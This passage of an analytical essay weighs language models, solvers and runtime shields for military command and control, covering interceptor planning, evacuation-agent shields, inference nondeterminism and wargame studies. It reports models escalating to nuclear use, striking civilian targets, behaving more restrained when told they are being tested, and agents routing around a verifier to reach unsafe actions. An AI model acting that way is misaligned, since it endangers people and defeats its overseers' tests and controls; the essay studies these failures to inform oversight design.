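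Engineers can deal with this by using a heuristic to compute a plan quickly, then letting the solver improve it until a deadline. If the heuristic finds a valid plan, the crew always has one to use. But even with a deterministic solver, the final plan may vary from run to run, because a busy computer completes less of the search before the deadline.

The kill probabilities in the formula are also uncertain, because they are estimates from tests and simulations, and an enemy may behave differently. If the true probability against A were 0.83 instead of 0.80, the best plan would be to send one interceptor at A and two at B, but the battery would lose only 0.03 by following the original plan. Small errors often matter little because they change the best plan only when two plans are nearly equal.

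A wrong assumption can do more damage. The formula treats misses as independent, so it gives two shots at A a 0.96 chance of destroying it. If A carries a jammer that defeats either every interceptor or none, the second shot adds nothing, and the plan that the solver rated at 2.80 has a true expected loss of 4.40. The plan rated at 2.96 would have been better, even though the solver's proof was valid for the formula it was given.

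The values are matters of judgement. Raising B's value from 6 to 7 also changes the plan, and nobody can measure whether a power station is worth 6 or 7. With a solver, somebody at least has to write the number down, so a commander can see it and dispute it. But Autenrieb and Ostermann emphasise that weights engineers tune for one situation may not suit another.

### Language models on the same problems

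To avoid setting such weights, Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center asked a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets using distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities. In a simulation with ten interceptors, ten non-manoeuvring targets and three defended sites, the interceptors stopped every target. The Hungarian method, a mixed-integer solver and an auction algorithm did about as well. Each query to the model took one to two seconds.

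This is weak evidence of the model's own ability. In the published procedure, the Hungarian method makes the first assignment, and the model is prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better, so a model that copied its input might have done as well. A sample response in the paper repeats the previous assignment exactly, but its explanation describes two interceptors as having new targets. The design also falls back on a conventional solver if the model repeatedly gives unusable answers or takes too long.

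Tso and colleagues ran a larger test with stronger models, giving six of them 200 problems from ten fields. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every constraint on 65% of the problems, and on 30.5% it also came within 0.1% of the best possible score. Valid answers had average scores between 89% and 96% of the optimum, so the models' main weakness was in satisfying all the constraints at once. In crew assignment, where one choice can affect coverage, workload and qualifications together, fewer than 1% of answers were valid. The comparison favours solvers, because the benchmark includes only problems that Gurobi had already solved to a proven optimum.

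*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 55.9% of them, and the next best model for 29.5%. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for all 80 of the hard job-shop problems, which involve ordering work on shared machines, but for only 4% of the hard problems in one project-scheduling family.

Some models also broke more or fewer constraints when the researchers listed the same constraints in a different order. Reordering constraints can affect a solver's speed, but not which plans it accepts. Two officers in a headquarters could describe the same situation to such a model, and one could get a valid plan while the other got an invalid one.

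Language models have done better at finding sequences of actions, such as which package to load onto a truck and where to drive next. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared them with conventional planners, programs that search for such sequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best conventional planner, given 30 minutes per task, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random characters, Gemini still solved 231, so it was not relying only on familiar words.

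In that test, any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners are still far better than language models at finding the shortest plan. These planners also run on a single processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips, which would be a problem on a ship or at a field headquarters with poor communications.

The models could not use a solver in any of the three benchmarks, and companies have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what a language model can do now. A better argument for solvers is based on what each kind of software can guarantee. A simple program can check a language model's plan and rerun the model if the plan is invalid. But a language model's answer that no plan exists comes with no proof, and a crew that believes it may let through a missile they could have stopped.

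## The case for hybrid designs in which fixed code checks the model

A solver's guarantees apply only to the problem it is given, and a headquarters rarely receives its problems as variables and constraints. It receives radio messages, intelligence reports and orders, often written in a hurry. Language models interpret such text far better than hand-written rules can. Advocates of hybrid designs would therefore have a model interpret the text and fixed code control what happens as a result. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military, argues similarly in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that a general-purpose model might coordinate a workflow, but narrow functions that testers have accredited for one purpose should carry out the tasks.

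Fixed code can solve a formal problem that the model has written, take over from a learned controller that is approaching a limit, or check each action and block the forbidden ones. Each design provides a different guarantee.

### Translating text for a solver

In the earlier example, a battery with three interceptors faces two incoming missiles. If an officer reports that only one interceptor can reach missile A in time, an LLM turns the report into a constraint for the solver. The solver's plan obeys every constraint in the formal problem, however unreliable the LLM is.

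But nothing guarantees that the formal problem matches the report. If the LLM leaves out the reach limit, the solver assigns two interceptors to A and reports an expected loss of 2.80, with a proof that no plan does better. One of those interceptors cannot arrive in time, so the true expected loss is 4.40, versus 2.96 for the correct plan.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that will not run from translations that run but encode the wrong problem. The first kind does little harm because the solver reports an error and the LLM can try again, but the second produces no warning. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that even a valid problem with a solution may yield a plan that does not do what the user asked.

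Published error rates vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) had the right meaning. PDDL describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it.

In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different formal language. They wrote 600 scheduling problems with between 5 and 100 actions, some of which had to finish before others could start. An answer counted only if it was valid and took the shortest possible time. LLMs that planned unaided fell from 96% correct at five actions to 5% at 100. When the LLMs wrote the problem for CP-SAT, a constraint solver, they averaged 94% overall and scored 83% at 100 actions. When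 they used a version of PDDL that handles durations, they scored zero on the largest problems because their translations contained only about a tenth of the dependencies between actions.

The tests used lighter models such as Gemini 3 Flash, so leading models would probably do better both with and without a solver. But a headquarters cannot assume that an error rate measured on another translation task will apply to its own, because changing only the formal language took these models from near-total failure to 94% success.

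Changing circumstances cause further errors. On simulated kitchen tasks, the CP-SAT method was right 98.8% of the time when the task stayed fixed and 46.1% when events changed it partway through. Accuracy rose to 84.5% when the LLM edited only the constraints that an event affected, instead of rewriting the whole problem. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a simulated game. When one model translated cautiously, without guessing at facts it had not observed, 96–97% of its failures came from leaving the player's old location in the problem file. A military planner that made this mistake would produce a plan that was correct only for a battery's old position. Fixed code could prevent this error by taking positions directly from the tracking system, so that the LLM never copies them.

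When rules exist only as text, a person can check their translation into formal logic. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to translate a user's rules, then put the logic back into English and asked the user to confirm it before a model checker tested the plan. Twelve users rated the results better with these features, but the ratings do not measure how many mistranslations users would catch. If an LLM also writes the English version, that version may hide a mistake in the logic. A fixed template is safer because it can print only what the constraint contains, and an officer who reads "no limit on interceptors against A" has a fair chance of noticing that a limit is missing.

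### A verified controller in reserve

An officer can read a constraint before a planned strike, but nobody has time to read one while an aircraft is in a dive. Engineers who build fast-moving machines often use the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the design as a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. The broader term for this approach is *runtime assurance*.

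The monitor has to hand over to the simple controller before the system reaches a limit, while the simple controller can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no rule yet, but nothing can stop it from hitting the wall.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers two metres between checks at a steady speed. The simple controller must therefore take over while the wall is at least 42 metres away, or slightly further if the complex controller might accelerate between checks.

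If the car starts in a state from which it can stop, and the monitor always hands over in time, the car never hits the wall, whatever the complex controller does. Engineers therefore do not have to verify the complex controller, and Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can replace it without repeating the verification. This suits the Pentagon's goal of adopting new models within 30 days better than a full proof does. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) also see the design as a possible route to certification, because neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

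Hybrid designs lose some performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the complex controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the simple one can recover. If they could certify the car's brakes for only half the deceleration, the car would need 80 metres to stop, and the complex controller would have to give up control almost twice as far from the wall.

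The best operational evidence comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises a human pilot. Flying a sound aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*). Pilots can override it, and probably would often if it interfered with ordinary low flying.

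In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its record shows that fixed code can rescue an aircraft from a controller that cannot be verified, in this case a human pilot. The record does not measure how often a machine-learned pilot would need rescuing.

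Learned models have flown aircraft with similar protection. In late 2022 DARPA and the Air Force began letting them fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Its "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the AI, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that each test was therefore no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

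In September 2023 the learned models fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they did not have to take control during the preparatory flights either. These reports are encouraging, but they cover only the pilots' decisions and do not show how often the automatic trips disengaged the AI.

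The magazine also reports that the original simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and engineers added them before live flights. A model can learn to win in simulation with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft, and a fixed limit is well suited to catching such errors. However, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The trips therefore had better information about the aircraft than a combat system would have about its enemy.

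An abrupt handover can itself be disruptive. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother method on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls. Their software blends the pilot's command with that of a backup controller, which makes a level turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin, which reaches zero at the edge of the region from which the backup can recover, and β determines how close to that edge the backup starts to act. λ rises from close to 0 far from the edge, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control.

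Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g, because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. The software also intervened well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The overshoots were harmless, but they illustrate a warning from Hobbs and colleagues that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model behind it.

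Testers should also pair a monitor with a controller they know is bad. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration at Collins in which a monitor chose between collision-avoidance plans from a neural network and a conventional backup planner. Some runs used a deliberately defective network. The presentation gives no success rates, but such a test is more informative than a flight on which the AI works well and the monitor never has to intervene.

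Many C2 decisions have no safe default like the F-16's climb. An air-defence battery that holds its fire cannot shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it also lets a real missile through. *GURU* proposes a different fallback. Learned agents make proposals, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and a validated solver or similar algorithm takes over if the engine rejects them. For the battery, the fallback could be the solver's own assignment. That plan would obey the stated rules, but unlike the F-16's climb, it would not guarantee that everyone survived.

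### A shield around an evacuation agent

Much staff work is easier to protect, because refusing an action usually leaves things as they were. An LLM agent acts by sending requests, or *tool calls*, to other software, for example to book an aircraft or share a file. A shield between the agent and that software is guaranteed to block every call it recognises as forbidden. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) assumes nothing about what the LLM will do and requires only that the surrounding software can intercept every call. Engineers could enforce that interception with a verified kernel such as seL4, which would keep the agent from reaching other programs directly.

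Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built a shield for an agent that arranges casualty evacuation, described in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). The agent reads requests for help, chooses landing zones, obtains clearance to launch, and shares medical records with hospitals, including those of allies. Such a system is plausible in the near term but is not in service. Kekatos and colleagues put the checks outside the LLM because armed forces buy models from suppliers who update them on their own schedule. A buyer cannot rely on retraining such a model but can control its connections to everything else.

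In one example, an agent makes four calls. It first requests an aircraft to fly under the protective medical marking, then plans a route across the front line, which a protected flight may take. Next, it amends the cargo list, adding ammunition in the free text while the cargo field still looks normal. Finally, it sends the aircraft across the line. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protected status, so displaying the marking is a misuse of the emblem. A check that examined one call at a time would miss this because the last call on its own is a permitted crossing.

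The shield therefore keeps a record of earlier calls and applies three kinds of check. The spatial check uses a network of places that includes both terrain and computer systems. It can test whether a threat lies within 4 km of a landing zone along a path that no terrain blocks. In one example, it rejects a landing zone 3 km from a threat but accepts another at 2.5 km because hills block the path. It can also test whether a medical record could reach a computer not authorized to hold it. The shield can then refuse the step that would open the route, before the record moves.

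The temporal check tests the order and timing of events. An aircraft may launch only if the agent has recently obtained both clearance and launch authority, and in an urgent case it must launch within an hour of the report. Permission to share one casualty's records with one partner does not cover any other casualty or partner.

The text check searches free-text fields for details that identify a casualty in a record nobody has marked as sensitive, and for cargo descriptions that contradict the official entry. Because it works by matching words, it can report only that a rule is "presumably" broken. The shield's operator chooses whether such a verdict blocks the call or goes to a person for a decision.

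All three checks support the refusal in the ammunition example. The aircraft's position triggers the rule, the history shows that it still has the marking, and the text reveals the ammunition. The shield shows the operator which rule it applied and which checks supported the refusal.

Before any call takes effect, the shield applies it to a copy of its world model, which records where everything is and who has approved what. It runs the checks on the copy, undoes the change, and lets the real call go ahead only if the result is acceptable. The shield can therefore stop a sequence at the step that would complete a violation, instead of reporting it afterwards. The checks take about five microseconds per event, so speed is not an obstacle.

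Kekatos and colleagues first tested the shield on nine sequences of calls that would break a rule and nine legitimate ones. Without a shield, all nine violations succeeded. Each check alone let seven through, and the best pair let three through. All three checks together, on the strictest setting, stopped every violation without refusing any legitimate sequence. A filter that examined single calls missed six of the nine violations and refused three of the legitimate sequences. It could not detect, for example, that someone had already authorised the release of a record.

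The full shield again made no mistakes when tested on 400 random variations. In an early run, however, it had refused all 33 legitimate sequences of one type because two of its rules looked up the same permission in different ways. The hand-written tests had missed this fault.

The largest experiment simulated 400 complete missions. To isolate the shield's effect, Kekatos and colleagues used a simple deterministic planner instead of an LLM. The planner searched for the fastest evacuation without accounting for the rules on releasing records. Without the shield, it completed every delivery but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the shield, it broke no rules and completed 85% of deliveries.

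The shield blocked at least one call in 308 missions. In 248 of these, the planner found a permitted way to continue, such as choosing another hospital or obtaining the missing authorisation. The other 60 missions failed because no hospital that met the rules was within reach. Blocked calls typically added two tool calls and one round of planning.

The 77% figure is not an estimate of how often a real agent would break rules, because the planner had no access to the rules and the researchers set how often the fastest hospital was forbidden. The comparison is still fair evidence that the shield works on missions of this kind. The 60 failures are harder to judge, because a commander might rather share a medical record improperly than leave an urgent casualty waiting. A real system would therefore need a quick way to reach someone who could grant an exception.

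A smaller experiment put a real LLM in control, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. When given malicious instructions, the model broke a rule in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield and in none of 12 with it. In episodes without malicious instructions, violations fell from one in 12 to none. With so few episodes, a result of 0 in 12 is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 24%. The shield also refused an average of 4.6 calls in each ordinary episode, compared with 2.4 in each malicious one, even though the unshielded model broke rules less often in ordinary episodes.

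Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They designed the attacks themselves, against their own rules, and a test suite built that way will overstate how well the system performs. The LLM was small, and a study they cite found that multi-step attacks on more capable models succeeded more than 90% of the time. The text check is only a word list, which an attacker could defeat by rephrasing. An independent program confirmed the results of the temporal check, but those of the spatial and text checks have not been independently confirmed.

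Their broadest lesson would apply even to a shield with perfect rules. A check protects only if every action with the same effect passes through it and the agent cannot issue the authority that the check requires. They learned this from faults in their own prototype, which they found late and corrected. Proving that the rules are right would not have revealed either problem, so anyone who buys a shield needs a full list of what the agent can do and who can grant each permission.

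### Bad actions that break no rule

A shield cannot stop an action that its rules allow. Suppose an LLM proposes firing all three interceptors at missile A and none at B. No interceptor would cross the airliner's route, so a shield that protects the route would approve the plan, even though its expected loss is 6.08 and a better plan would reduce it to 2.80. The evacuation shield has a similar gap, because a hospital may be entitled to a casualty's records but have no surgeon. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet express the rule that a casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility, because its rules cover only the past and present.

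Blocking an agent's bad actions may not lead it to good ones. In one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a shield blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and rates the evidence for it as very uncertain because it comes from one study. By contrast, the evacuation planner recovered from 81% of its refusals, but its programmers had told it how to respond to each kind of refusal, and an LLM might respond less sensibly.

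When engineers can score a plan, fixed code can check its quality as well as its compliance with rules. It can compare the LLM's interceptor assignment with a solver's and reject the LLM's if it is much worse, which would catch the plan that ignores B. But a battery with that solver could simply use the solver's plan and keep the LLM for translation. A shield is more useful for work that nobody can score, such as drafting an order or choosing between two reasonable courses of action. In that work, only the model and its human reviewers can prevent a bad choice that the rules permit.

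A shield could help human reviewers by removing plans that break a rule. A battle manager who no longer has to check whether a plan uses infrared weapons in cloudy weather has more time to consider whether the plan makes sense. However, automation bias could lead staff to assume that a plan is good because it passed the checks.

The objection is most serious when the shield and the model rely on the same wrong information. A shield that used the same track as the Patriot battery would have let the battery fire at the Tornado. Auto GCAS rarely has this problem, because terrain is fixed and an F-16's position can be measured precisely. A shield over a targeting system would depend on reports about who is inside a building, which may be old, mistaken or the product of deception.

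Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to supplement confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A force that follows their advice could reasonably give a shielded evacuation agent more freedom with records and routes, where written rules cover much of the serious harm. It would have less reason to relax its supervision of a shielded model that nominates targets, because a strike on the wrong building can satisfy every rule the code can check.

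## Whether the fault lies in variation or in error

A shield blocks the same forbidden actions however much the model behind it varies from run to run. Engineers can also remove the variation, because it comes from the way software runs the model. A trained neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with fixed parameters, and a computer that does the same calculations in the same order gets the same result. Critics of LLMs in C2 nevertheless often object to the variation itself, and Cummings's plot of AI systems assumes that neural networks are non-deterministic.

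### How an LLM comes to vary

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "hold" has a probability of 0.6 and "fire" has 0.4, the software will pick "fire" in about four runs out of ten. A temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which here is "hold". Engineers can repeat random picks if the software records its seed, the starting number from which it generates them.

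Rounding adds more variation, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. An LLM's arithmetic is more precise than this, but it involves billions of sums. Rounding differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely. Then a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

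The order of the sums changes with the load on the server. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. An identical batch would produce identical answers, but no user controls how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation to changing batch sizes rather than to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blamed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on the lab's work, also identifies batch size as the largest source of variation.

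In September 2025 the lab reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab replaced the parts of the software that added numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

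The repair slowed the software. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the repaired version, about 60% longer. The lab had made little effort to optimise the repaired version, so the delay may shrink. A staff with hours to plan could easily tolerate it, but an air-defence crew might not be able to.

A repeatable model would help most after something has gone wrong. Investigators could reproduce a bad recommendation from the logged input, then delete one intelligence report and see whether the recommendation changes. Developers could check that a correction works on the case that prompted it, and auditors could confirm that a logged answer came from the approved model. But the repaired software repeats its answers only on the same hardware and software versions. An armed force that adopts new models every month would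 need to keep the old ones, and the machines that ran them, for as long as it might want to investigate their recommendations.

In the lab's experiment both birthplaces were right, since Queens is part of New York City. If the most likely answer had been wrong, the repair would have produced the same mistake 1,000 times.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the failure to the way the battery's software calculated time.

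Once Patriot's radar had detected a possible Scud, the software used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only the radar returns from a small area around that point, called the range gate. An error in the time would put the range gate in the wrong place.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer had room for 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each tenth of a second therefore came out short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000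 tenths of a second:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere in its report. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The battery would have lost the missile at either speed, because a Scud fell outside the range gate once the system had run for about 20 hours.

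Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which hardly matters. The error did damage because the software subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors in the two times no longer cancelled out. When the Army adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had written a more accurate conversion but had not inserted it in all of the about half a dozen places where it was needed.

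The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when it received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and Patriot loses a Scud at a shift of 50%, so a battery could run for only 20 hours before it lost its target. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

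The clock error was perfectly repeatable. Any battery with the same software had the same error after the same number of hours, which is why GAO could tabulate it and one correction fixed it everywhere. The warning also depended on data recorders, which Israeli commanders had attached to their batteries. American commanders had decided against using them for fear of shutting the system down. Even an accurate clock might not have saved the barracks, since, as Skeel mentions, there were serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

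### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known early evidence against using LLMs for military decisions comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

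In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave LLMs and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the LLMs were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario.

If randomness were the main cause of escalation, lowering the temperature should prevent it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried this in a version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.33, a fall of 48%, and narrowed the spread between runs. Randomness and bad decisions therefore overlap as problems, probably because random sampling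 sometimes selects a drastic action to which the model assigns a low probability.

Changing the instructions helped more. Elbaum and Panter left the temperature at 1 and used fewer than 50 words to ask the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the average score by 57%, to 2.76. They conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature, because users without technical training can control escalation with little effort. But if so few words can reduce escalation this much, other words may increase it, and the staff who write them may not realise it.

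Wording can matter even when its meaning stays the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written advice to a president about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They scored the difference between pairs of answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated any score above 0.25 as a real difference in content.

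At temperature 1, no model gave a consistent pair of answers. One pair from GPT-4 scored 0.73. In the first answer, the model withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs and put off sending more troops. In the second, it spent $200 million on automated defences for the fleet and authorised crews to use flares and sound cannons.

The researchers then set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The answers still differed, for most models by about as much as when the researchers repeated a single prompt at temperature 0.2. Some of this variation may have come from the companies' servers, which in 2024 did not guarantee identical answers even at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature did help, since the differences were smaller than at temperature 1, but wording alone could still change a model's advice without random sampling.

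Differences in advice are not always errors, because a president may have several reasonable options. Bombing a hospital is more clearly an error. In a simulated air conflict, Drinkall had one model at a time play six nations, each taking up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 possible actions included strikes on airbases and warships, but also on hospitals, refugee camps and other purely civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its 30 runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, respectively. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so if every nation used all of its actions, civilian strikes made up about 0.4% to 1.4% of the total, depending on the model.

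A tester who ran Gemini-2.5 once would have had a five-in-six chance of seeing no civilian strike. If the model were repeatable, one run would be enough to learn what it did in that exact scenario. But it might still strike civilians every time in some scenarios and never in others, and the tester would have to find out which.

### What the 2026 tests add

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, with more than 300 turns in total. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

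Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every one of them against the other models. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A human leader facing imminent defeat might also take more risks. But a buyer should worry that good behaviour in one set of tests was such a poor guide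 to behaviour in the other.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from restraint more clearly. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying which country the model was advising and how the situation was framed, and asked each question five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others.

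Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions: its five answers to a question all agreed 72% of the time. It also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, at 25%, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. Repeating the questions would therefore have shown most of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations to be unstable, but repetition does not reveal an error that a model makes consistently.

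Jensen and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1 and shuffled the order of the options each time, so their figures reflect both random sampling and sensitivity to order. Setting the temperature to zero would remove only the randomness from sampling. The study also had no correct answers to compare the models' answers with. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

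A change that has nothing to do with the war is harder to defend. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The questions covered every combination of high and low values for five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

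That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell, by between 5 and 27 points. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. Chupilkin asked each question ten times in each form, so random sampling cannot explain a shift this large. A model may therefore look more restrained in a test that is labelled as one than it will in a headquarters.

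*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar effect in a dispute over Greenland, in which all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

The 2024 results are out of date as a measure of how aggressive LLMs are. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Payne's figures are much higher, but they count whole games, in which a model had many chances to use a weapon and was playing to win. Sensitivity to wording, however, has persisted in much newer models. Companies have released stronger models since Chupilkin's test, and an armed force would need to test those separately.

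### Which property matters most

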